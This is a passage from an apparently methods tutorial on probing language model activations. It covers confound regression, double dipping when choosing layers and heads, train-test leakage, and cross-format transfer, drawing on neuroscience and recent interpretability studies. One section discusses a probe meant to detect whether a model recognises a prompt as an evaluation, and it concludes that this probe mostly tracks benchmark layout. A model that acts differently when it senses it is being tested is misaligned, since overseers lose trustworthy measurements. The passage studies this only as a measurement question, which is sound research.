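By contrast, Rane and colleagues lost 100 to 250 training cases when they subsampled, and their main result was no longer significant. They preferred to oversample, repeating cases from the under-represented combinations until the training data were balanced. The repeated cases have to stay within the training data, because the classifier could correctly label a copy in the test set just by having memorized the original.

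In their preprint, Snoek and colleagues extend the criticism to matching before data collection, arguing that it also produces an unrepresentative sample. This argument has some force for studies of people, because a researcher can't change a person's brain size. It is much weaker for prompts, because a researcher can write every item in every format and so doesn't discard any for being hard to classify. The result still holds only for the words in the pool.

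### Regressing the feature out

Regression keeps all the prompts and changes the activations. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per prompt and one column per dimension, and let $C$ be a table with a column of ones and a column with each prompt's length. The first step is to estimate how each dimension changes with length:

$$\hat\beta = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top X$$

The second is to subtract the part that length predicts:

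$$X_{\text{corr}} = X - C\hat\beta$$

If the researcher regresses a surface feature out of the activations once for the whole dataset and then trains and tests the probe, accuracy can fall below chance. This happened in Snoek and colleagues' brain data, where accuracy was significantly below chance in every analysis of one type of scan.

The extreme case makes the reason easy to see. Suppose length correlates perfectly with the task, and there are 50 prompts for each of two tasks. After the correction, both tasks have exactly the same average in every dimension. Now put 45 prompts per task in the training set and 5 in the test set. By chance, the antonym prompts in the training set will average slightly higher in some dimension, say by 0.02. Since the overall averages are equal, the antonym prompts in the test set must average lower in that dimension, by

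$$\frac{45 \times 0.02}{5} = 0.18$$

The probe learns that high values indicate antonyms, but in the test set the reverse is true. Each dimension contributes a small error of this kind, and the errors add up. In simulated data with no signal, Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy fell further below 50% as either the feature's correlation with the target or the number of dimensions grew. With a perfect correlation and 1,000 dimensions, accuracy reached 0%. In a separate simulation with only 5 dimensions and a correlation of 0.65, the method worked well. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, so the bias could be severe.

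The solution is to estimate the effect of length from the training prompts only, separately for each fold:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{train}} = (C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1} C_{\text{train}}^\top X_{\text{train}}$$

The same estimate then corrects both sets:

$$X_{\text{train,corr}} = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test,corr}} = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}$$

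The test prompts no longer influence the correction, so their averages don't have to offset those of the training prompts. In the simulations without signal, accuracy stayed at chance for every correlation and number of dimensions. In the brain data, the score fell from as much as 0.85 to about 0.7, which is well above chance but lower than the score from brain size alone. Snoek and colleagues conclude that this is the only method they tested that appears to control for confounds properly.

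An equivalent correction is possible in similarity analysis. For the straight-line prompts of Yousefi and colleagues, a researcher could build a second matrix of how similar the numbers in each pair of prompts are, and remove its contribution before comparing the activations with the slope hypothesis. Such analyses usually don't use cross-validation, so the bias from using the whole dataset doesn't arise.

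### Prompt length, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 200 antonym prompts and 200 synonym prompts from an existing dataset, and the synonym prompts are longer on average. The probe's input is the model's 4,096-dimensional activation vector at the final arrow.

1. For each prompt, count the tokens before the arrow with the model's own tokenizer.
2. Train the planned classifier on the token counts alone. If it scores at chance, a linear probe is unlikely to gain much from length. If it scores 70%, say, check whether the activations predict length.
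3. Divide the prompts into five folds with equal numbers from each task, keeping prompts that share a query or a word pair in the same fold.
4. Set one fold aside. On the other 320 prompts, regress each of the 4,096 dimensions on length. In one dimension, this might give a predicted activation of 0.30 + 0.01 × length.
5. Subtract the predictions from the training activations. Then do the same for the test prompts with the same coefficients. A test prompt with 60 tokens and an activation of 0.95 has a predicted value of 0.90, so its corrected value is 0.05.
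6. Train the probe on the corrected training activations and test it on the corrected test activations. Any rescaling of the dimensions should also use only the training prompts.
7. Repeat for the other four folds and average the accuracies.
8. Try to predict length from the corrected activations, using the same folds. If this still works, the correction has missed something.

The code that Snoek and colleagues published performs steps 4 and 5 as part of a standard machine-learning pipeline, which makes it hard to fit the regression on test data by accident.

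If the probe still beats chance after length is regressed out of the activations, a linear effect of length is not the whole explanation. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the regression removes everything in the activations that length can predict. Length correlates with the task, so this includes part of any real task signal. Rane and colleagues also mention this risk.

A short calculation shows how large the loss can be. Let the task be $y = \pm 1$, let $c$ be length scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $r$ be their correlation. Suppose one dimension depends only on the task, so that $x = \tau y + \varepsilon$. The regression finds a slope of $\tau r$ for length anyway, and after the correction the average for each task is

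$$\tau y \,(1 - r^2)$$

If length and task have a correlation of 0.65, the correction shrinks the gap between the tasks by 42%. It also adds some noise, because length varies within each task. If everything is normally distributed, a probe that scored 84% before the correction will score about 70% afterwards, even though length had no effect of its own on the activations. The drop in the brain data is close to this, so we can't tell from it how much the original classifier relied on brain size.

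### Where regression fails

Ordinary regression removes only linear effects. Suppose all antonym prompts have 50 tokens, while half the synonym prompts have 40 and half have 60. Both tasks average 50 tokens, so length and task are uncorrelated. If some activation dimension is low for prompts of about 50 tokens and high for shorter and longer ones, the regression will have zero slope and remove nothing, and even a linear probe can separate the tasks perfectly. The check in step 2 would also miss this if its classifier is linear.

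More flexible probes can use more of the confound information that the correction leaves behind. Rane and colleagues tried four types of classifier, and in some cases the two nonlinear ones could still detect a confound after linear regression had been used to remove it. Snoek and colleagues suggest making the regression nonlinear too. For length, one simple way to do this is to replace the single length column in $C$ with a separate column for each range of lengths. The regression then removes any effect of the range on the average activation, linear or not, as long as the training data contain enough prompts in each range.

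The number of training prompts limits how many columns the regression can use. With 320 training prompts, a regression on 320 independent columns fits every training activation exactly, so the residuals left for the probe are all zero. Regression is therefore practical for length, position or a handful of separators, but not for vocabulary, which would need a column for each word.

Regression also can't help when only one task uses a given format. If every antonym prompt has a colon and every synonym prompt has an arrow, the correlation between task and format is 1 and the factor $1 - r^2$ is 0. The correction then removes every difference between the average activations of the two tasks, and a linear probe falls to chance whether or not the model represents the tasks. Subsampling doesn't work either, because there are no antonym prompts with arrows to keep. This is why accuracy had to fall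 to chance when Sahoo and colleagues included the name of the benchmark among their format features.

A few prompts that break the pattern don't help much. If 95 of 100 antonym prompts have colons and 95 of 100 synonym prompts have arrows, the correlation between task and separator is 0.9, and regression leaves 19% of the original gap. Balancing by subsampling would keep only 20 of the 200 prompts, five for each combination of task and separator, so any conclusion would depend heavily on the ten prompts with the unusual separator for their task. Writing another 90 antonym prompts with arrows and 90 synonym prompts with colons takes little time and removes the correlation completely.

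## Choosing layers, tokens and heads without reusing the test data

A researcher who probes every layer of a model at several tokens gets dozens of accuracies. Reporting the highest as the result overstates how well a probe can decode the task, because the highest accuracy is partly luck. Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and to measure the result.

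*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a researcher who finds that a population of neurons does not respond to a manipulation overall, then splits the neurons by their earlier activity and finds a significant difference between the groups. The split can produce this difference from noise even if the manipulation does nothing, because neurons that happened to be quiet at first tend to be more active at the next measurement, and unusually active ones tend to be quieter.

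### Decoding a task from random numbers

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how badly selection can distort decoding. They scanned people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They then tried to decode both the judgement task and the object's category from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area.

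They first used all the scanning runs to find voxels that responded differently to any two conditions (p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests). Only then did they split the data, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. They repeated the analysis on random numbers, and then repeated both versions with voxels selected independently of the test data:

| Data | Voxel selection | Task accuracy | Category accuracy |
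| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain scans | All runs | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Random numbers | All runs | About as high | About as high |
| Brain scans | Independent of test runs | Chance (50%) | About 75% |
| Random numbers | Independent of test runs | Chance | Chance |

The classifier was trained only on the odd runs, but the selection step also used the even runs. Among many voxels, some will by chance favour the same condition in both sets of runs. Selecting on all the runs keeps those voxels, so a pattern that the classifier learns from noise in the odd runs also appears in the even ones.

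A stricter selection threshold doesn't solve the problem. In a second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison was falsely significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity in A.

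Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted analysis and they could not measure how large the distortions were. In their own brain data, the task result disappeared after the correction, but the category result remained.

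### The best of 84 probes

Suppose a model has 28 layers and a researcher probes each one at three token positions, which makes 84 probes. There are two equally common tasks and 100 test prompts, and none of the activations contains any information about the task. Each probe's accuracy then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5\%$$

The highest of 84 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.44 standard deviations above the mean. The expected accuracy of the best probe is therefore

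$$50\% + 2.44 \times 5\% \approx 62\%$$

On pure noise, a single probe at a location chosen in advance would score 62% or more only about 1% of the time, but the best of 84 probes would do so 59% of the time. A researcher who tests the best probe as if it were the only one will therefore often get p ≈ 0.01 by chance.

The real inflation is lower because the 84 results aren't independent. Each layer adds to the previous layer's activation, so probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If the 84 results were equivalent to 20 independent ones, the best would average about 59%. But researchers also choose between types of probe, regularisation strengths and numbers of demonstrations, and every such choice made on the test prompts gives them more results to pick from.

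More test prompts also reduce the bias from selection. With 1,000 prompts, the best of 84 independent null results averages only about 54%. Selection can't explain the near-perfect accuracy of Li and colleagues' probes. They tested each probe on 350 activations, with chance at 7%, so the best of 84 null results would average about 11%. Double dipping is most likely to mislead when the test set is small and the accuracy is modest, such as 62%.

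One remedy, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend considering first, is to report every location instead of selecting one, and to correct for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction for 84 probes, a probe must classify at least 67 of 100 prompts correctly to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 59 for a single probe. This correction is too strict when layers are correlated. A permutation test accounts for the correlation if every shuffle repeats the whole search and records the best accuracy.

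In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) shows that correcting for tests across many layers can remove a result's significance. Yen trained probes to detect conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge, then tested them on a different kind of conflict, in which the model silently corrects a date while summarising a biography. Yen compared the probes with 2,000 random directions in each of 21 layers. At layer 18 the probe beat the random directions with p = 0.046, which rose to 0.93 after a Holm correction (somewhat less strict than Bonferroni). Only layer 28 remained significant, and it lost significance when the random directions followed the variation in the tested activations.

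*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the source of the permutation formula given earlier, is named after a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity because the analysis had not corrected for testing many voxels. The paper argues that interpretability has deeper problems than this one, which a standard correction can fix. The correction does seem to work for probes, but it doesn't give an accurate estimate of the winning probe's accuracy. That estimate requires data that played no part in choosing the probe.

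### How much selection matters in practice

The usual solution is to choose the place on validation data and measure accuracy on test data. If $A_s$ is the accuracy at place $s$ (a layer and a token position), the researcher reports

$$R = A_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \arg\max_s A_s^{\text{val}}$$

Two recent studies compared this with picking the best test score and found very different amounts of inflation. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, using 12 layers per model and 800 examples for most tasks. Picking the best layer on the test folds raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task.

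In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied neural networks that process EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Picking the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small test sets probably contribute to this, since one of the benchmarks has only 159 test recordings, from four people. The 0.034 isn't purely inflation, though, because choosing by noisy validation scores can also select a layer that is actually worse.

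Selecting on the test set also biases claims about where information is located. Jeon and colleagues asked whether an earlier layer does better than the output layer. If the output layer is one of the candidates, the best test score is always at least as high as the output layer's, so the output layer can at best tie. Choosing the layer on validation data instead reversed the comparison in 9 of 36 cases. The same bias would affect a claim that a language model represents tasks in its middle layers if the only evidence is that the highest of 28 accuracies came from a middle layer.

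*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, chose one layer per model on a validation set and left the test set untouched. For the Qwen model, the validation set contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. A layer chosen on so few cases may not be the best one, but the choice doesn't bias the test result because the test data played no part in it.

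### Word pairs on both sides of the split

Splitting the prompts at random doesn't keep the training and test data separate if the same items recur in different prompts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, describes this problem as entity-level leakage. Its dataset contains several questions about each scientist, so an ordinary 80/20 split puts questions about the same person in both the training and test sets. No question appears twice, but a probe can learn something about a person from one question and use it on another.

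Few-shot prompts leak even more easily, because each contains many items. Suppose a task has a pool of 100 word pairs and every prompt uses ten of them at random as demonstrations. Two prompts then share at least one pair about two thirds of the time. With 80 training prompts, the chance that a given pair appears in none of them is

$$0.9^{80} \approx 0.0002$$

Almost every demonstration in the test set has therefore also appeared in training, even if no two prompts are the same. A probe could learn which task each pair belongs to and score well without any information about the relation the pairs share. The straight-line prompts of Yousefi and colleagues had a similar weakness, because the same lines appeared on both sides of their random splits.

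Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects earlier results, some too high and others too low, from probes that used a model's activations to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. One probe, which used the difference between the activations for the two replies, scored 84.5%. The data included each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, and Kirin had split the rows at random, so test rows could be exact negatives of training rows. Accuracy fell to about 61% after Kirin kept each pair on one side of the split and separately fixed how the program shortened long conversations.

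The other probe judged one reply at a time and scored 21.75%, where chance was 50%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe relied on features of the conversation and gave the test reply its partner's label. Kirin originally published this low score as evidence that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies. The probe scored 54.9% when the data was split so that both replies in a pair were in the same set.

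Yen found the same effect in a dataset of paired examples with opposite labels. A probe at layer 8 was right 24.4% of the time after a random split by row and 56% after a split by example. Accuracy after a random split by row is also a bad basis for choosing a layer, because it partly reflects how easily a probe can recognise the recurring items at each layer.

The same can happen with matched prompts, as the first-word and last-word lists showed. Word pairs that share a word therefore belong on the same side of the split, even if they come from different tasks.

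### A procedure for probing 84 places

The following procedure keeps both the choice of place and the training of the probe separate from the final test:

1. Put word pairs that share a word into one group, across all tasks. "Big → large", "large → big" and "big → small" all go together.
2. Divide the groups into six parts before writing any prompts. Set one part aside for the final test.
3. Write each part's prompts using only its own word pairs, for both the demonstrations and the queries.
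4. Count the words, pairs and queries that occur in more than one part. As Kirin says of pairs, the count must be zero.
5. For each of the 84 places, train a probe on four of the five remaining parts and test it on the fifth. Rotate through all five and average the accuracies.
6. Choose the place with the highest average. Make any other choices, such as the regularisation strength, in the same way.
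7. Retrain the probe at that place on all five parts and test it once on the final set.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method to choose among 32 layers. It takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training data, keeping related examples in the same fold, and then evaluates the probes on separate datasets.

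The final test set can be used only once. If a researcher gets a disappointing result and changes the layer or drops some prompts before testing again, the set has become validation data. A new test then needs new prompts, which cost far less than new brain scans.

When there are too few word pairs to set some aside, nested cross-validation lets every part serve as test data in turn. For each test part, the researcher repeats the whole selection on the other parts, then trains the chosen probe on them and tests it. With five outer parts, four inner ones and 84 places, the selection requires

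$$5 \times 4 \times 84 = 1{,}680$$

probes, plus five final ones. Linear probes train quickly, and the language model has to process each prompt only once.

Nested cross-validation is easy to get slightly wrong. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three folds, A, B and C. To test on A, they chose the layer that did best on B and C. But the probe they had tested on B was trained on A and C, so A had some influence on the choice. A fully nested version would train on B and test on C, then train on C and test on B. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a held-out word may end in the same token as a training word. The second problem matters more for their subject, because a probe could identify the token and return the last letter learned for that token.

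The outer folds may choose different layers, in which case the average accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the layer search, rather than a probe at any one layer. If the five folds choose layers 12, 13, 12, 14 and 13, we can reasonably say the task is easiest to decode around layer 13. If the choices are scattered between layers 5 and 26, the accuracy may still be valid, but the data don't support a claim about where the task is easiest to decode.

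Researchers can avoid the search by choosing the layer, token or head in advance, for example by using the layer that worked best in an earlier study with different prompts. Neuroscientists do the same when they choose a brain region by its anatomy. However, the chosen layer may be a bad one for the new tasks, so a failed probe is weak evidence about the other layers.

### Selecting attention heads by similarity

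The search is much larger for attention heads, of which Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120. Representational similarity analysis can narrow them down by measuring how similar each head's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then comparing these similarities with a hypothesis matrix that marks which prompts share a concept. The heads with the closest match best group the prompts by concept.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, selected heads in this way with 1,050 prompts and summed the outputs of the best ones to form "concept vectors". These had higher similarity scores of the same kind than function vectors did. For single heads, this advantage is guaranteed on the prompts used for the ranking, since the top-ranked head has the highest score by definition. How high it scores is informative, but the score may partly reflect luck or the particular words in those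 prompts.

The 1,050 prompts form about 550,000 pairs of prompts, so luck probably adds little to the chosen heads' scores. The specific words in the prompts are a bigger concern, and computing the scores on prompts built from new word pairs would test for their effect. Opiełka and colleagues used separate prompts to test whether the vectors could change the model's answers, so those results don't have this problem.

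Luck can matter much more when the comparison matrix is small. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by how closely they matched EEG recordings of people completing eight abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs, so each head is compared with the brain data on just 28 values. If these values and the 5,120 heads were independent, the best of 5,120 random heads would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the brain data. Correlations between heads lower this figure, but dependence among the 28 values can raise it.

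Pinier and colleagues' main result comes from removing the top-ranked heads and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell, not from those high scores. There's no particular reason for a head that matches the brain data by chance to matter for accuracy, so using the same prompts for ranking and removal wouldn't be double dipping. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow data to be reused when the result would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect.

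Noise in the ranking could still make the heads that match the brain look less important than they are. Across 17 models, removing heads that matched the brain data lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than removing random heads, compared with 42.6 points for heads ranked by their effect on the answer. Pinier and colleagues conclude that similarity to the brain is a poor guide to which heads matter. But if many heads ranked highly by luck, removing them would have much the same effect as removing random heads, even if the heads that truly match the brain were important. Comparing rankings from two separate halves of the participants would show how reliable the ranking is.

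### Why a confound survives a clean split

Keeping the test data separate does not remove a confound. A probe that recognises country names can identify capital prompts even if every country in the final test set is new to it and the researcher chose the layer without looking at that set. Its test accuracy is a good estimate of its accuracy on similar prompts, but it would be a mistake to attribute that accuracy to the relation between countries and capitals.

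Different checks reveal the different faults:

| Check | Place chosen on test data | Word pairs shared across the split | Surface-feature confound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the activations with random numbers and repeat the whole analysis | Above chance | Chance | Chance |
| Test the chosen probe on prompts with new word pairs | Accuracy falls | Accuracy usually falls | Accuracy stays high |

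The boundary between leakage and a confound depends on which prompts the claim covers. If a probe does well because it saw "hot → cold" in training, testing it on new pairs removes the advantage, which exists only because the pool of pairs is small. If it does well because many antonyms begin with "un-", new antonyms won't remove the advantage, since many of them will also begin with "un-". Removing it requires changing the prompts, for example by leaving out words with the prefix.

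The same applies to the 75% accuracy for object category in the brain scans. Double dipping can't explain that result, because it remained when the voxels were selected independently. But pictures of different kinds of object usually also differ in shape and texture, and no way of dividing the scanning runs can separate those differences from category.

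## Testing across prompt formats, label words and languages

Testing on more prompts of the same kind can't reveal that a probe only recognises country names, so the test prompts have to differ in kind. In a cross-format test, a researcher trains a probe on prompts in one format and tests it on another, for example training on prompts with arrows and testing on multiple-choice questions. A probe that relies on something found only in the first format will fail. The same procedure works for other changes that don't alter the task, such as new label words or another language.

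### Filling in the table

Three formats give nine combinations of training and test format, and linear probes are cheap enough to run all nine. As with any other split, the word pairs in the test prompts should be new in every combination. These are invented accuracies for separating antonym prompts from synonym prompts, where chance is 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on arrows (%) | Tested on question-and-answer (%) | Tested on multiple choice (%) |
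| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrows | 95 | 29 | 66 |
| Question-and-answer | 28 | 94 | 58 |
| Multiple choice | 88 | 73 | 71 |

The diagonal (95%, 94% and 71%) shows each probe's accuracy when it is tested on the format it was trained on, which is what an ordinary probing study reports. The multiple-choice probe has the lowest of these accuracies, but it is the only one of the three that works reasonably well in every format.

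The numbers come from a simple model in which the activations contain two signals, one for the relation and one for the prompt's length. Antonym prompts are longer in the arrow format, synonym prompts are longer in the question-and-answer format, and the two are equally long in the multiple-choice format. The probes trained on the first two formats rely heavily on length, so each is mostly wrong on the other's format.

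An accuracy of 29% is as informative as one of 71%, since reversing the probe's answers would turn one into the other. An accuracy of 29% means that some feature predicts the task in opposite directions in the two formats, and the researcher should look for that feature.

Let $m_A$ be half the difference between the two tasks' average activations in format A, and suppose the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best linear probe for format A then uses $m_A$ as its weights. If its threshold lies midway between the tasks in both formats, its accuracy on format B is

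$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A \cdot m_B}{\sigma\,|m_A|}\right)$$

In units of $\sigma$, the relation and length signals in the example are 1.2 and 1.13 for arrows, 0.6 and −1.43 for question-and-answer, and 0.55 and 0 for multiple choice. The product $m_A \cdot m_B$ is the same in both directions, so if one of two mirrored cells is below chance, the other should be too. The two accuracies can still differ because accuracy also depends on the signal strength in the test format, so the arrow probe scores only 66% on multiple choice while the multiple-choice probe scores 88% on arrows. No probe in this model can exceed 71% on multiple choice, so each cell is best compared with the diagonal cell in its own column.

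Asymmetries can also reflect a real difference in processing. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, a brain study, tests a theory that consciously seen stimuli go through all the processing stages that unseen ones do, plus additional ones. If so, a decoder trained on unseen stimuli should work on seen ones, but one trained on seen stimuli may fail on unseen ones because it relies on activity they lack. The same reasoning would apply if multiple-choice prompts involve everything that open-ended prompts do, plus a comparison of the options. But the brain study had more correct trials with seen stimuli than with unseen ones, which could also make seen stimuli easier to decode. Researchers comparing prompt formats can avoid this imbalance by using equal numbers of prompts in each format.

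A change of format may also shift all the activations together. Suppose a probe would have 88% accuracy in the new format, but the shift moves its output for every prompt by three standard deviations towards "antonym". The probe then answers "antonym" almost every time, and its accuracy falls to 52%. The AUROC stays at 0.96 because the shift doesn't change how the prompts rank. A cross-format table should therefore report AUROC alongside accuracy. Subtracting each format's average activation removes the shift, provided the mix of tasks is the same in each format.

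### A probe with under 3% accuracy

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reports a probe whose accuracy fell far below chance. The probe was meant to tell whether a prompt came from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. Devbunova first trained it in the usual way, on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages of similar length.

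Devbunova then swapped the formats, using a second language model to rewrite user messages as benchmark questions and taking casual test prompts from the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. At layer 24, the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as tests and none of the casual test prompts, so its accuracy was under 3% with the two groups weighted equally. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

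A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, labelled 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and 100% of the casual test prompts as tests. The activations therefore contained information that separated the classes, which the first probe hadn't learned to use. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but it could have learned to recognise the datasets instead. It was evaluated on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, and all the casual test prompts came from one of them. An opening line from a dialogue also gives little sign of a test, so labelling it as ordinary use may not be a mistake. Testing the probe on a casual benchmark absent from its training data would be more convincing.

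How well a probe transfers can also depend on the prompt template, even when training and testing use the same one. The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separate true statements from false ones. Without instructions, a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements at layer 25, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred only weakly. When the prompts instructed the model to assess truth, the averages rose to 1.0 and 0.96, respectively.

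### Seven relations in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues ran the fullest cross-format study of in-context tasks, using similarity analysis to select attention heads. Their prompts covered seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts per relation in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice), 1,050 in all. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

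The score of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ compares $S_{\ell j}$, the cosine similarities of its outputs at the last token, with the hypothesis matrix $D$:

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\,(S_{\ell j},\, D)$$

An entry of $D$ is 1 if two prompts demonstrate the same relation, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. The researchers built concept vectors from the highest-scoring heads. For function vectors, they ranked the heads as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged each head's effect on the answer over all three formats.

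The score includes comparisons within a format as well as across formats. Each relation has 150 prompts, which form 11,175 pairs, and 3,675 of these (about a third) share a format. A head that represented "antonym" completely differently in each format would still get credit for the same-format pairs. Excluding those pairs from the correlation would give a stricter score.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by question type. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90 within a question type, even across different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped more by relation but kept some information about format, and their average similarity within a question type was 0.55.

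The two rankings also select mostly different heads. The last column here gives the overlap to expect if both had picked 100 heads at random:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

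Opiełka and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent the relation and drive the model's answers. The top few heads for each clearly differ, but the overlap in the top 100 is about three to seven times what chance would give, so the two properties tend to occur in the same heads.

### Adding the vectors to ambiguous prompts

Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could change what the models do. They wrote prompts that mixed three demonstrations of one relation with two of English-to-French translation, then added a vector for the first relation to the activation at the last token. Without this vector, the models tended to translate the query.

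For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". These are the largest increases after adding an antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

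The French function vector produced the beginnings of French antonyms (such as "sucré" and "doux"), and the multiple-choice function vector produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Across the relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats. The researchers chose the strength of the addition and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so the antonym results may be slightly too favorable.

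Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, which suggests that they carry a general signal for "foreign language". In another experiment, adding concept vectors from English prompts to prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, so concept vectors don't simply promote English words.

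Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without demonstrations. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors can strengthen a task the prompt already shows, but that starting one requires function vectors. Another possibility is that the chosen heads respond to the relation without contributing much to carrying it out. The researchers also did not find these heads when they moved head outputs between formats and measured the effect on the answer.

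### What differs and what stays the same

The open-ended and multiple-choice prompts differ in several ways besides question type, including the number of demonstrations: open-ended prompts have five and multiple-choice prompts have three. The experiment with fruit names on a grid showed that the number of demonstrations alone can shift activations, so it may account for some of the gap between question types. Comparing English with French avoids this problem because the prompts in both languages have five demonstrations.

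The prompts also differ in their last token. Open-ended prompts end in a colon, while multiple-choice prompts end in an opening bracket, after which the model has to produce a letter. Opiełka and colleagues partly controlled for this by adding multiple-choice prompts that end in a colon and ask for the word itself. Function vectors still grouped by format, so neither the bracket nor the letter fully explains the grouping.

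The features that stay the same across formats are a bigger problem for the concept vectors. Both English formats draw on the same collections of word pairs, and the French prompts use translations of English words. In all three formats, past-tense prompts contain verbs and plural prompts contain nouns. Multiple-choice prompts still contain the label vocabulary, even though their answers are letters. Each question lists four words from the task's outputs, so a three-shot prompt shows 16 of them, compared with five in an open-ended prompt.

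A head could therefore group prompts by relation across all three formats just by responding to the kinds of words they contain. Antonyms and synonyms are the best pair for testing this, because their vocabularies overlap most. A score computed only on those two relations, with different word pairs in each format, would be a much better test of whether the head responds to the relation itself than the score over all seven.

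### Demonstrations and instructions

Describing a task in words changes the prompt more than a new layout does. An instruction to name a country's capital need not mention any cities, so a probe trained on demonstrations cannot identify the task from the instruction by detecting city names.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, made this comparison with function vectors on 50 tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals". To find the heads that matter, they took each head's average output on prompts with good instructions and inserted it into prompts where uninformative text replaced the instruction. The uninformative text was random tokens, a Wikipedia extract or an instruction for another task, matched to the original instruction in length and probability.

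Adding the resulting vectors to prompts with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared seven heads in both Llama-3.2-3B models and four in both Llama-3.1-8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt don't produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors capture, and that the mechanisms partly overlap. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 0.6 heads on average in the smaller models and 0.4 in the larger ones, so the observed overlap is about ten times the chance level and as notable as the difference.

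In most models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they contained different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the activations.

Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads chosen with one kind of prompt with activations from the other. Heads chosen with instructions mostly worked better with demonstration activations than heads chosen with demonstrations did with instruction activations. The instruction heads also had larger effects on the answer in the demonstration setting than the demonstration heads had in the instruction setting. They take this as a sign that instructions rely on heads with a minor role in demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads matter less for instructions.

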